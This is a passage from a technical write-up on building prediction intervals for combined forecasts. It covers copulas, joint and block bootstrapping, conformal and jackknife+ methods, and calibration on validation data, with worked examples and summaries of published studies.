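Most of the improvement came from correcting the experts individually. Replacing the Gaussian copula with independence made little difference. When Save compared the copulas on their own, Frank's copula predicted the errors on a new question better than independence 44% of the time and worse 56%. A cautious Gaussian copula, which allowed for dependence only within groups of strongly related experts, was better 39% of the time, worse 24%, and no different in the remaining cases.

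Save chose his model's settings partly by their performance on the same studies, so its lead may be smaller on new data. He also allows that dependence may matter but be hard to estimate, which seems likely to me. The average study had nine or ten experts, and its roughly 12 test questions are far too few to estimate the some 40 correlations between them. His results show that modelling dependence is difficult with so little data, but not that the experts' errors were independent.

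He found that Jouini and Clemen's method produced distributions that were too wide, which is puzzling because they were too narrow in Kallen and Cooke's dispersion panel. One possible reason is that a copula with strong dependence gives more weight to outcomes that would give all the experts similar PITs. If the experts disagree, their PITs are most alike for outcomes above all their forecasts, where the PITs are all near 1, or below all their forecasts, where they are all near 0. The method could then shift probability towards these outcomes and make the distribution too wide. If so, the same formula can produce distributions that are too wide or too narrow, depending on how strong the fitted dependence is and how much the experts disagree.

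Karagedikli, Vahey and Wakerly (2019), in *Improved Methods for Combining Point Forecasts for an Asymmetrically Distributed Variable*, had more success with a Gaussian copula that links past outcomes to past forecasts. Its typical error was about 40% lower than an ordinary regression's for the American central bank's interest rate and about 4% lower for economic growth. The interest rate stayed close to zero for years after the financial crisis, so its distribution was far from normal, which the copula method could allow for. The comparison covers only point forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the method would give good intervals.

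### Copulas that link different outcomes

Many forecasting papers use copulas to link several outcomes rather than several forecasts of one outcome. *Density forecast transformations* (Mogliani and Odendahl, 2024) joins forecasts for different dates. Someone with separate distributions for growth in each of the next four quarters needs to know how the quarters are related before working out a distribution for the whole year.

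In *CoCopula*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2026) add up forecasts for 1,149 solar power sites in three American electricity systems. They simulate the sites' output with the same steps as above, except that they add the results instead of averaging errors. When they assumed independence between sites, their 90% intervals for total output covered 13% to 26% of outcomes. With a Gaussian copula, the intervals covered 60% to 66%.

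The copula's coverage was too low partly because the forecasts for individual sites were too narrow, especially around sunrise and sunset. Coverage reached 93% to 94% only after Moradi and colleagues used past outcomes to adjust the intervals for total output. The correlations in their copula are between output at different sites, so they don't show how wide the interval should be around an average of several forecasts for the same site.

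## Bootstrapping the combined forecast

The bootstrap draws from past errors, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a copula. *pintervals* (2026), a paper about software for prediction intervals, describes its simplest form. The analyst collects a model's errors on past cases, draws from them at random with replacement thousands of times, and adds each draw to the new point forecast. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95% interval. The past errors must be representative of future ones and roughly independent over time, but they don't have to be normally distributed.

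### Joint and separate resampling

Each bootstrap draw should consist of every forecaster's error from the same randomly chosen date, so that the resampled errors preserve the correlation between forecasters.

| Quarter | Forecaster A's error | Forecaster B's error | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each forecaster's errors have a variance of 2.5, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. We divide by 4 instead of 3 when computing the variance because the bootstrap treats the four quarters as the whole population. If we draw whole quarters, the error of the average is always −1.5 or 1.5, so its variance is 2.25.

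If we instead draw A's and B's errors independently, there are 16 equally likely pairs, and the variance of the average is only 1.25. The errors cancel completely in four of those pairs, although the real average always missed by at least 1.5. The independence formula gives the same variance, ¼ × 2.5 + ¼ × 2.5 = 1.25. Taking more draws would estimate this wrong variance more precisely but would not correct it. In the example of five forecasters with an error correlation of 0.7, resampling each forecaster's errors independently would give a variance of about 0.20 instead of 0.76.

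Joint resampling preserves other patterns in the forecasters' errors besides their correlation. For example, if all the forecasters miss in the same direction in a crisis, the simulation draws all their errors from a crisis quarter together, so no formula is needed to describe the pattern.

With fixed weights, drawing whole dates is the same as drawing from the combined forecast's own past errors (the last column of the table), so thousands of draws provide no more information than a sorted list of those errors. With 40 past errors, each makes up about 2.5% of the draws. The ends of a 95% interval therefore fall on the borders between the two lowest errors and between the two highest, and which errors are used depends on how the software rounds. If the errors are independent and their distribution doesn't change, an interval from the lowest to the highest covers 95.1% of new outcomes on average,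 while one from the second lowest to the second highest covers 90.2%.

As with the covariance matrix, keeping the individual errors is useful when the forecasters' accuracy has changed. We can divide each past error by that forecaster's standard deviation at the time, draw dates at random, and multiply all the standardized errors from each date by the forecasters' current standard deviations. In the earlier crisis example, this would give about the same interval as the covariance matrix, without assuming normal errors.

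### From the variance of an estimate to a prediction interval

A prediction interval, as freerangestats.info explains, has to allow for doubts about the model and its parameters as well as for the randomness of the outcome itself. For a combination of fitted models, a complete bootstrap therefore resamples three things:

- The future shock is the part of the outcome that even perfectly estimated models would miss. Each simulated outcome needs a random draw of it.
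- The parameters of the component models would have been different with different data. The analyst has to refit every model to each resampled data set.
- The weights, if the analyst estimated them, are uncertain for the same reason, so each replication should estimate them again.

Many bootstraps only resample and refit, so they measure only the variance of an estimate. Suppose a forecast is the average of 40 past observations that have a standard deviation of 1. Resampling the observations and recalculating the average gives a 95% interval of about ±0.31. This is a confidence interval for the long-run average, and it would contain the next observation only 24% of the time. Adding a random shock to each recalculated average widens the interval to about ±1.98.

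*A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes how to calculate confidence and prediction intervals for a single model. The spread of the refitted models' forecasts gives the confidence interval. The prediction interval uses the same forecasts, each with a random draw from its own model's residuals added. Forecasts several steps ahead need a new draw at every step.

The bootstrap can also count parameter uncertainty twice. Errors from real past forecasts, made with models fitted only to earlier data, already include the effect of badly estimated parameters, while residuals include much less of it.

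Estimated weights cause a similar problem, because fitting them makes past errors look too small. A resample of 20 dates leaves out about 36% of the original dates on average. Errors on the omitted dates are a better source of shocks, because the weights were refitted without those dates.

### Blocks of consecutive dates

Drawing one date at a time destroys any relation between one quarter's errors and the next quarter's. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* shows that this relation can be strong in combined forecasts. The block bootstrap preserves it by drawing runs of consecutive dates, again keeping every forecaster's error on each date, and joining the runs into an artificial record.

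For a forecast of a single quarter with fixed weights, drawing past errors in blocks instead of one at a time makes almost no difference, because each error still comes up about equally often. Blocks matter for an average over several quarters. Suppose the combined error has a variance of 1, and the correlation between errors is 0.5 for adjacent quarters and halves with each further quarter between them. The error of a four-quarter average then has a variance of 0.52. Drawing single quarters would give 0.25, and if the errors are normal, the resulting 95% intervals would cover only 83% of outcomes. Blocks of four quarters give the right variance on average.

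Resampling in blocks also matters for parameters and weights, because they depend on the whole record. In the same example, drawing errors one at a time would understate the standard deviation of a long-run average error by 42%, and using blocks of four would understate it by 17%. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence, but a short record contains few of them, with only five non-overlapping blocks of eight in forty quarters.

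Resampling that preserves correlations both between forecasters and over time can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, Hounyo and Lahiri (2023) tested whether all members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters are equally good. Their resampling kept both kinds of correlation, as well as the gaps where members had not responded. They found convincing evidence that some forecasters are better than others, contrary to an earlier study by D'Agostino and colleagues.

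### Regressions that leave variables out

In another paper, *Estimating the variance of a combined forecast*, Hounyo and Lahiri (2023) deal with uncertainty in the parameters. They study an average of regressions that predict one outcome from different sets of variables. Every regression includes the same core variables and some selection of optional ones, so most leave out something that affects the outcome.

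The pairwise bootstrap, the usual bootstrap for regressions, draws dates at random, keeps each date's outcome together with its predictors, and refits every model. Hounyo and Lahiri show that it is not valid for an average of such models, because its variance includes an extra term related to the models' bias.

The term arises because the residuals of an incomplete model contain the effect of the omitted variables as well as the real shock. If we hold the predictors at their observed values, the omitted effect biases the model's estimates by a fixed amount but doesn't make them vary. The pairwise bootstrap redraws the omitted effect along with the shock and so includes it in the variance. For example, if the shock has a variance of 1 and an omitted variable unrelated to the included one adds 0.5 to the residual variance, the bootstrap standard error of the included variable's coefficient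 is about 22% too large.

The remedy is to take the shocks from a model that omits nothing. Hounyo and Lahiri's 2021 draft gives the steps:

1. Fit a full model with every variable that any component uses, and save its residuals.
2. Resample these residuals, in blocks if they are related over time, to make one artificial series of shocks.
3. For each component model, keep the predictors as they were and add this same series of shocks to the model's fitted values. The sums are artificial outcomes.
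4. Refit each component to its artificial outcomes, make its forecast, and combine the forecasts with the fixed weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 999 times and calculate the variance of the combined forecasts.

Because all the components receive the same shocks, their estimates go wrong together, as they would in reality.

The draft's theory assumes that the omitted effects shrink as the record grows. The unwanted term should then shrink too, so the practical case for the new method depends mostly on its performance in records of ordinary length. The draft tests this with artificial series of 200 observations and an equally weighted average of 32 regressions. The rival bootstrap resampled the component models' own residuals, keeping all those for a date together, and gave nearly the same results as the pairwise bootstrap. The rival's estimates of the combined forecast's variance had a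 much larger mean squared error than the new method's. Resampling the full model's residuals in blocks also did much better than a direct formula for the variance.

The draft then applies the method to the Taylor rule, which relates a central bank's interest rate to inflation and the output gap (the difference between actual and sustainable output). Four measures of inflation and six of the output gap give 24 versions of the equation. Hounyo and Lahiri fitted them to American data from 1983 to 1997 and averaged the coefficients. The table gives the standard errors of those averages.

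| Method | Inflation coefficient | Output gap coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling each model separately, in blocks | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| Resampling all the models' residuals together, in blocks | 0.376 | 0.169 |
| Resampling the full model's residuals, in blocks | 0.090 | 0.042 |
| Average standard error of the 24 single models | 0.096 | 0.043 |

The independence formula explains the first row. If 24 estimates with standard errors of 0.096 were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.096/√24, or 0.020. The new method's 0.090 is only 6% below the average for single models, which implies a correlation of about 0.87 between the models' estimates. In 2004, Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon reported 0.045 for the inflation coefficient. Hounyo and Lahiri got the same figure by resampling the models separately, one date at a time, so the earlier bootstrap probably ignored the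 dependence between models.

The method in the second row follows the rule that errors for the same date belong together, so it preserves their dependence. But the residuals it resamples are too large for this purpose because they include the effects of omitted variables. The draft therefore rejects this method too, although the abstract of the published paper names only the pairwise bootstrap as invalid.

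A prediction interval should account for effects on the outcome that the component models omit, because they contribute to the combined forecast's error. Hounyo and Lahiri's variance can measure the uncertainty from estimating the parameters, but the future shock should come from the combined forecast's own errors, which include these effects. Used alone, their variance would give an interval for the combined forecast's average value over repeated samples.

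Their method also requires fixed weights. When the weights depend on the data, the variance depends on the exact size of the omitted effects, which are too small to estimate reliably. Hounyo and Lahiri conclude that no bootstrap can consistently estimate the variance in that case. Refitting the weights in every replication is probably still better than treating them as known.

### Forecasts made in one step or in several

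Models in a combination may divide time differently. An iterated forecast for a quarter predicts the first month, uses that prediction to predict the second, and so on. A direct forecast predicts the total for the quarter at once. McLean and Dark (2023), in *Prediction intervals for model combinations of direct and iterated forecasts*, published in a bulletin of the Treasury of the Australian state of Victoria, propose a bootstrap for combining the two. For a forecast one quarter ahead, it works as follows:

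1. Put the residuals of all the models in a table with one row for each month, and pick a row at random.
2. Add the direct model's residual in that row to its forecast for the quarter, and spread the result evenly over the three months.
3. Add the iterated models' residuals in the same row to their forecasts for the first month. Average the results with the direct model's figure for that month.
4. Let the iterated models predict the second month from this average, and add the residuals in the next row of the table. Do the same for the third month.
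5. Add up the three monthly averages to get one simulated quarter. The percentiles of many such quarters are the ends of the interval.

The iterated models need three consecutive rows because the direct model's residual covers the whole quarter. If consumption fell in all three months, for example, the iterated models should use the errors from those months. The procedure doesn't refit the models, so it omits parameter uncertainty.

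McLean and Dark tested their intervals on Australian household consumption from 2003 to 2022. They used two combinations, one averaging 13 models and the other averaging five. Some models used monthly or daily data such as credit card payments and oil prices. The table gives the actual coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Intervals | All quarters | Without the financial crisis and the pandemic |
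|---|---|---|
| Larger combination | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| Smaller combination | 81.3% | 91.8% |
| Four single models | 74.7% to 86.7% | 86.9% to 98.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 75 quarters, 61 of them outside the two crises. In the other 14 quarters, each combination's interval contained the outcome only five times. The models failed to predict the start of either crisis, when consumption fell below the intervals, and then lagged behind the recovery, when consumption rose above the intervals.

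A forecaster doesn't know in advance whether the next quarter will be normal, so the figures for all quarters are a better guide to what users would have experienced than McLean and Dark's conclusion that their intervals are reliable in normal times. The test also provides little evidence about the month-by-month part of the procedure, because the consumption figures are quarterly and the forecasts were for only one quarter ahead.

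### Models trained on resamples of the same data

Machine learning often uses the bootstrap to create the component forecasters. Bagging trains many models on resamples of one data set and averages their predictions. The models' errors are almost identical because the models share most of their data and the same future shock affects every error. If each of 20 models uses the average of its own resample of 40 observations as its forecast, the correlation between their errors is about 0.98, and the independence formula's 95% intervals would cover about 34% of outcomes.

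Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, avoid estimating these correlations by measuring the error of the average directly. With $T$ training cases, their method has four steps:

1. Train one model on each resample of the training cases.
2. For each training case $t$, average the predictions of only those models whose resamples happened to leave it out. The distance between this average and the true outcome is $R_t$.
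3. For the new case, let $\hat f_{-t}$ be the prediction from the same group of models. Calculate $\hat f_{-t}-R_t$ and $\hat f_{-t}+R_t$ for every $t$.
4. Let $k$ be $(1-\alpha)(T+1)$, rounded up. The upper end of the interval is the $k$th smallest of the $T$ upper values, and the lower end is the $k$th largest of the $T$ lower values.

With 40 training cases and a nominal coverage of 90%, $k$ is 37. The method needs no extra training because it reuses the models that bagging has already trained. Leaving out each of the 40 cases in turn and training 20 new models each time would require 800 models in total.

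The interval covers at least $1-2\alpha$ of outcomes, whatever the data's distribution and however accurate the models are, so a nominal 95% interval covers at least 90%. The proof takes each pair of the $T+1$ cases, including the new one, and compares their errors under models fitted without either case. If the interval misses the new case, that case has the larger error in at least $(1-\alpha)(T+1)$ of its $T$ comparisons.

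Suppose $s$ cases have a record this extreme. Each of them fails to have the larger error in at most $\alpha(T+1)-1$ comparisons. These $s$ cases also have $s(s-1)/2$ comparisons with one another, and in each of those at least one of the two fails to have the larger error. So

$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\le s\,[\alpha(T+1)-1],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s\le 2\alpha(T+1)-1 .$$

The new case is as likely as any other to be among the $s$, so the chance of a miss is below $2\alpha$.

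That last step requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It also requires the number of models to be random, so that the procedure treats the new case exactly like the old ones. Kim and colleagues don't expect the second requirement to matter when there are many models.

The original jackknife+, which retrains the model without each case in turn, has the same guarantee. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proves that the ordinary jackknife does not. The ordinary jackknife puts all the errors around the prediction of the full model, which was trained on one more case than the models that produced the errors. In practice, the coverage of both versions should usually be close to $1-\alpha$.

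Kim and colleagues tested their method on data about violent crime, comments on blog posts and the use of medical services. They trained three types of model on 40 cases at a time. Coverage was close to the 90% target, and the intervals were not consistently wider or narrower than those from retraining, which is much slower. The study used only ten random splits of each data set, too few to reveal small departures from 90%.

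Quarterly economic data are not exchangeable, because their order matters. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a related method, EnbPI, that Xu and Xie published in 2021. For each case, it also averages only the models that were not trained on that case, but it replaces old errors with new ones as outcomes arrive. Its coverage is at best approximately right, and that requires a long record, errors whose behaviour stays the same over time, and dependence between errors that fades quickly enough.

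### Failures that are not in the record

No form of resampling can produce a shared failure that isn't in the record. If the record covers only 40 quiet quarters, joint resampling reproduces the error sizes and correlations of quiet quarters. A new kind of shock could make every forecaster miss by more than ever before, and the bootstrap would not reflect that risk even if we drew whole dates or long blocks.

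Suppose a shock that misleads the whole panel occurs in one quarter in 160 on average. A record of 40 quarters has a 78% chance of containing no such shock, and the bootstrap will then assign it zero probability. If the record contains one such quarter, it makes up 2.5% of the draws, four times its true frequency. Taking more draws corrects neither error. Only a longer record, or a judgment from outside it about how often such shocks occur and how large they are, can improve the estimate.

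## Widening intervals with validation data

An analyst can use past combined forecasts and their outcomes to estimate how far to widen an interval, without knowing why the forecasters' errors are correlated. These $T$ forecasts and outcomes should be validation data, meaning that they were not used to fit the component models or choose the weights. Each combined forecast's error already includes any error the forecasters shared, so the correction needs no correlation matrix or copula.

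### A single multiplier

Suppose the combined forecast for date $t$ came with a claimed standard deviation $s_t$, from the independence formula or any other method. The simplest correction multiplies every claimed standard deviation by

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{e_{c,t}}{s_t}\right)^2},$$

the root mean square of the past errors, measured in claimed standard deviations. A value of 2 means that errors have typically been twice as large as claimed.

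In the example of five forecasters with an error correlation of 0.7, the average's error has a standard deviation of 0.872, but the independence formula gives 0.447. With a long record, the multiplier is therefore 1.95, which widens the interval from ±0.88 to the correct ±1.71.

The multiplier also corrects overconfidence. If the five forecasters also believed their standard deviation was 0.72 instead of 1, the independence formula would give 0.322 and the multiplier would be 2.71, so the interval would again be ±1.71. Bias increases the multiplier too, but correcting the forecast is better. If the combined forecast were too low by 0.5 on average, the multiplier would give an interval of ±1.97, while adding 0.5 to the forecast first would reduce it to ±1.71.

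For independent normal errors with mean zero, the multiplier's standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{2T}$ of its value. The third column of the table shows the average coverage, over many possible validation records, of intervals that extend 1.96 corrected standard deviations to each side. The last column gives the value from the t distribution with $T$ degrees of freedom that should replace 1.96.

| Past outcomes | Standard error of the multiplier | Average coverage with 1.96 | Number needed for 95% |
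|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 89.3% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 22% | 92.2% | 2.23 |
| 20 | 16% | 93.6% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 11% | 94.3% | 2.02 |
| 100 | 7% | 94.7% | 1.98 |

Even five outcomes raise the average coverage in our example from 68.5% to 89%, but the coverage still varies from one record to another. With 20 outcomes, a multiplier one standard error too low gives 90% coverage, and one that is one standard error too high gives 98%. Errors that persist from one quarter to the next make the multiplier less precise. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further quarter, 40 quarters give only as much precision as 24 independent ones, and the multiplier's standard error is 14% instead of 11%.

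A single multiplier can't correct errors in how the width changes from one forecast to the next. For example, the independence formula widens the interval too much when forecasters drop out. If three of the five leave, the multiplier estimated for all five gives ±2.70, but the correct interval for the remaining two is ±1.81. The analyst then has to estimate a new multiplier from averages of those two forecasters' past forecasts.

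### Letting the width follow disagreement

Weather forecasters face a similar problem with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from several runs of a weather model with different starting conditions or different physics. The runs' disagreement is usually too small to serve as a variance, but it may still show which days are hard to predict. Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, which Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses validation data to decide how much attention to pay to it. The outcome has a normal distribution with

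$$\text{mean}=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i f_i,\qquad \text{variance}=a+b\,S^2,$$

where $S^2$ is the ensemble variance, or disagreement, and $a$ and $b$ can't be negative. The usual way to fit the coefficients is to minimize the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, over past forecasts. The CRPS penalizes errors at every quantile of a distribution in much the same way as the interval score does at two of them.

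Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on calm days and 1.5 on stormy days, and half of all days are stormy. If disagreement is 0.1 on calm days and 1.1 on stormy days, the regression should give $a=0.05$ and $b=2$. The resulting 95% intervals are ±0.98 on calm days and ±2.94 on stormy days. An interval of constant width must be ±2.47 to cover 95% of outcomes. Its average interval score is 6.19, which is worse than the regression's 4.68.

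In our example with five forecasters, disagreement is unrelated to the size of the average's error, so the regression should give $b=0$ and $a=0.76$, which makes the width constant. Intervals proportional to the forecasts' standard deviation would need to be 33% wider on average to achieve 95% coverage. If we fit $a$ and $b$, we don't have to assume in advance whether disagreement predicts the size of the error, although a short record may give a poor estimate of $b$.

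### Forecasts for a calendar year

The width can also depend on other things the forecaster knows in advance, such as how much of the year remains. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, studied forecasts of growth or inflation for a whole calendar year. A forecast made in November of that year should be much more accurate than one made in January of the year before. But the German forecasts in the study were made on so many different dates that each exact horizon had only about 2.5 past errors on average.

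Krüger and Plett's remedy was to pool errors from all horizons and fit a smooth curve. In their simplest model the errors are normal, and the standard deviation at a horizon of $h$ weeks is

$$\sigma_h=\frac{\theta_1}{1+\exp\{-(h-\theta_2)/\theta_3\}} .$$

It rises with the horizon and levels off at $\theta_1$, reaching half that value at $\theta_2$ weeks. The parameter $\theta_3$ sets how gradual the rise is. As in the weather regression, they chose the parameters by minimizing the CRPS. They also tried two methods that don't assume normal errors, and an average of the three methods' endpoints.

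The German data contain 1,307 growth forecasts from ten institutions for 1991 to 2022. The American data are the average forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, 320 each for growth and inflation. The survey's panelists also report probabilities, so Krüger and Plett could compare their intervals with those from the panel's average distribution. The table gives results for nominal 80% intervals.

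| Forecast | Source of the interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German growth | Past errors, normal model | 79.1% | 2.71 | 5.81 |
| US growth | Past errors, normal model | 76.6% | 2.30 | 4.11 |
| US growth | Forecasters' own probabilities | 85.9% | 2.97 | 4.48 |
| US inflation | Past errors, normal model | 78.4% | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| US inflation | Forecasters' own probabilities | 85.9% | 2.25 | 3.35 |

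In this case validation data made the intervals narrower. The American panel's intervals were too wide, especially late in the year, when most of the outcome was already known. This could be partly because the survey combines the forecasters' distributions in a linear pool, which adds their disagreement to the spread. But when Krüger and Plett averaged the forecasters' quantiles instead, the intervals became narrower, their coverage fell, and the interval scores hardly changed. The forecasters' own distributions must therefore have been flawed as well. When each horizon was tested separately, the averaged method was significantly better than the survey at the three shortest horizons for growth and at four of the five shortest for inflation, although the growth results depended on the version of the test.

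Krüger and Plett treated each institution's forecast as a separate case in the German data, so only the American results are for a combined forecast. All the results come from cross-validation, in which the intervals for one year use errors from every other year, including later ones. A forecaster in 1995 could not have used the errors of 2009, so the study is a weak test of whether past errors predict the size of future ones. Even with later errors included, the intervals around many of the growth forecasts for 2020 made before the pandemic did not contain actual growth.

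A large number of forecasts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. All the forecasts for one year share the same outcome, so the 1,307 German errors cover only 32 outcomes. In Krüger and Plett's simulations, the normal model's 80% intervals covered 77.9% of outcomes with 500 forecasts spread over 30 years. Coverage was 78.1% with 1,000 forecasts over the same 30 years and 78.6% with 500 forecasts over 60 years.

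Newspapers often print growth forecasts for the current year and the next side by side, and the study's most useful practical result may be how much their uncertainty differs. In mid-September, an 80% interval for German growth was about ±0.34 percentage points for the current year and ±2.01 for the next.

### Reshaping the pooled distribution

Validation data can also correct a whole distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan studied two corrections for the linear pool's excess width. The spread-adjusted pool multiplies each distribution's spread around its own median $m_i$ by the same number $c$ before averaging:

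$$G(y)=\sum_i w_i\,F_i\!\left(m_i+\frac{y-m_i}{c}\right).$$

For our five forecasters, the pool's average variance becomes $c^2+0.24$, so $c=0.72$ gives the correct 0.76. However, the adjustment can't remove the 0.24, which comes from disagreement among the forecasters. If the five errors were independent, disagreement would average 0.8 and the correct variance would be 0.2, so no value of $c$ could make the pool's average variance correct.

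The beta-transformed pool has no such limit. It passes the pooled probability through the distribution function $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

$$G(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\!\left(\sum_i w_iF_i(y)\right).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ this is the ordinary linear pool. Equal values above 1 make the distribution narrower, equal values below 1 make it wider, and unequal values also shift it to one side. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that some choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the PITs a variance of 1/12, the same as for calibrated forecasts. They fit the weights jointly with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by maximizing the average logarithmic score over past cases.

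They fitted both pools on 500 days of forecasts and tested them on another 559. The forecasts came from an eight-member ensemble and predicted the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport two days ahead. The fitted values were $c=0.77$ and $\alpha=\beta=1.47$, so the transformed pool's 95% interval is the 88% interval of the linear pool it transforms. In the table, a higher logarithmic score is better, and calibrated forecasts have a PIT variance of 0.083.

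| Forecast | PIT variance | Typical standard deviation | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 0.069 | 2.00 | −2.041 |
| Linear pool | 0.057 | 2.15 | −2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.070 | 1.79 | −1.961 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.072 | 1.77 | −1.960 |

Both corrections improved the score by about 0.05, but their distributions were still slightly too wide in the test period. The individual members' distributions were also too wide, so the test days were probably easier to forecast than those used for fitting. In a second test, on daily American share returns, the linear pool was already nearly calibrated, and the transformations improved the score only from 3.469 to 3.470.

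A beta transformation can't correct every shape. Garratt, Henckel and Vahey (2022), in *Empirically-transformed Linear Opinion Pools*, use the history of the outcome instead of a formula:

1. Put random draws from all the past pooled forecasts together to form one long-run distribution of forecasts.
2. Draw from the current pool, and find the percentile of each draw in that long-run distribution.
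3. Estimate the distribution of all past outcomes.
4. Replace each draw by the past outcome at the same percentile. The new draws form the transformed forecast.

Garratt and colleagues pooled 28 models of American inflation and compared the transformed pool with the equally weighted one from 1990 to mid-2020. The transformed pool improved the CRPS by 14% one quarter ahead and by 33% four quarters ahead. A calibration test rejected only the equally weighted pool.

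Most of this gain probably came from moving the centre of the forecasts. One quarter ahead, the typical error of the point forecast fell by 13%, almost as much as the CRPS did. Too many outcomes fell in the lower tail of the ordinary pool and too few in the upper tail, so its inflation forecasts had tended to be too high.

The method also never compares a forecast with its own outcome, so randomly shuffling the past outcomes would not change the transformation. Gneiting and Ranjan describe a forecaster who always reports a mean of $-\mu$ when the outcome has mean $\mu$ and variance 1, where $\mu$ itself varies around zero with variance 1. Over time, these forecasts have the same distribution as the outcomes, so the four steps would leave them unchanged, even though their 95% intervals would cover only 62% of outcomes. We therefore still need to check past errors when using the transformation.

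### Why calibrating each forecaster first is not enough

Correcting each forecaster separately before combining the forecasts isn't enough to determine the interval for their average, because its width depends on how correlated their errors are. In our example, each of the five forecasters is already calibrated, with a 95% interval of ±1.96. The correct interval for their average is ±0.88 if their errors are independent, ±1.71 if the correlation is 0.7, and ±1.96 if the errors are identical. Each forecaster's own record would look the same in all three cases.

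Gneiting and Ranjan demonstrate this with three simulated forecasters. The outcome is the sum of four known influences and some noise. All three see the first influence, and each also sees one of the other three. Each forecaster makes perfect use of what she sees and is therefore calibrated. Their linear pool was wider than any individual forecaster's distribution, with a typical standard deviation of 1.94, compared with 1.57 for the beta-transformed pool. The transformation raised the logarithmic score from −1.922 to −1.886. The Seattle test showed the same thing with real data, since Gneiting and Ranjan had corrected each member's bias and spread before pooling.

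Correcting the component forecasts first can still help, particularly when some are much more overconfident than others, but the final correction has to use the errors of the combined forecast.

### Ranking the past errors

The multiplier assumes normal errors and can fail badly when errors are not normal. In the earlier example, five independent forecasters each usually miss by at most 0.1 but miss by 10 on 4% of occasions. Even with unlimited data, the multiplier gives an interval of ±1.75, which is just too narrow to allow for one large miss, so it covers no more outcomes than the averaged endpoints did.

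Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by ranking the past errors instead of squaring them. "Split" means that the data for fitting the forecasts and weights are separate from the validation data. The method has three steps:

1. For each validation case, calculate the absolute error $R_t=|y_t-f_{c,t}|$.
2. Let $k$ be $(1-\alpha)(T+1)$, rounded up, and let $q$ be the $k$th smallest of the $T$ absolute errors.
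3. The interval for the new case is the combined forecast plus or minus $q$.

With enough validation cases, this gives the forecasters just described an interval of about ±2, which covers 95% of outcomes.

The proof depends only on ranks. Add the new case's absolute error to the $T$ old ones. If the cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $T+1$. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when that rank is at most $k$. So

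$$P(\text{the interval contains the outcome})=\frac{k}{T+1}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The number of forecasters, their correlations and the shape of their errors don't appear in the argument.

A 95% interval needs at least 19 validation cases. With 19, $k$ is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so $q$ is the largest past error. With 18, $k$ would still be 19, but there are only 18 errors, so the only interval with guaranteed coverage is infinitely wide. The minimum is 9 cases for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. Treating errors above and below the forecast separately, which suits skewed errors, raises the minimum for a 95% interval to 39.

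Intervals based on the minimum of 19 validation cases can be unreliable. In our example with five forecasters, the largest of 19 absolute errors averages 1.87, so the intervals are on average 9% wider than the correct ±1.71, but their width varies a great deal from one validation record to another. In one record out of ten, the largest error is so small that the intervals cover less than 89% of future outcomes. With 99 validation cases, that 89% rises to about 92%.

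The guarantee also averages over easy and hard cases. In the weather example, an interval of ±2.47 covers 95% of outcomes over all days, but it covers almost every outcome on calm days and only 90% on stormy ones. Dividing each past error by that day's claimed standard deviation before ranking, and multiplying $q$ by the new day's claimed standard deviation, makes the width vary from day to day. If the claimed standard deviations are correct up to a common factor, coverage is then 95% on both kinds of day.

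### When the future differs from the record

Every method so far assumes that new errors will resemble the validation errors. Suppose our five forecasters had an error correlation of 0.3 during the validation period. The correct interval was ±1.30, and any of these methods would produce it with enough data. If the correlation later rises to 0.7, that interval's coverage falls to 86%, even though each forecaster is as accurate as before.

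The order of the errors can matter even if nothing changes. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* reports a correlation of about 0.54 between successive errors in Bates and Granger's original example, which averaged two forecasts of airline traffic in 1953. The average had a mean squared error of 150, compared with 188 for the better forecast. Adding half of the previous month's combined error to each new combined forecast reduces this to 103. These figures cover only 12 months, but the paper finds a similar pattern in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters.

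When errors persist from one quarter to the next, outcomes outside the interval tend to cluster. If errors are normal and successive ones have a correlation of 0.5, an interval with 95% coverage overall covers 98% of outcomes after a quarter with no error, but only 87% after an error of two standard deviations. Adding half the last error to the forecast would remove this pattern and allow a narrower interval.

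However, forecasters often don't know the last error in time. Excluding 2020 to 2022, the best fixed correction reduced the typical error of forecasts one quarter ahead by 14% for unemployment, 15% for both economic growth and industrial production, and 3% for consumer prices. But this correction uses an outcome that the statistical office hasn't yet published when the survey takes place. When the panel's own estimate of the current quarter replaced that outcome, the gain was 5% for unemployment and close to zero for the others. With the latest published outcome, it was 1% for unemployment and zero for the others. A forecaster who plans to narrow the interval should therefore measure the errors that remain after a correction based only on data available at the time of the survey.

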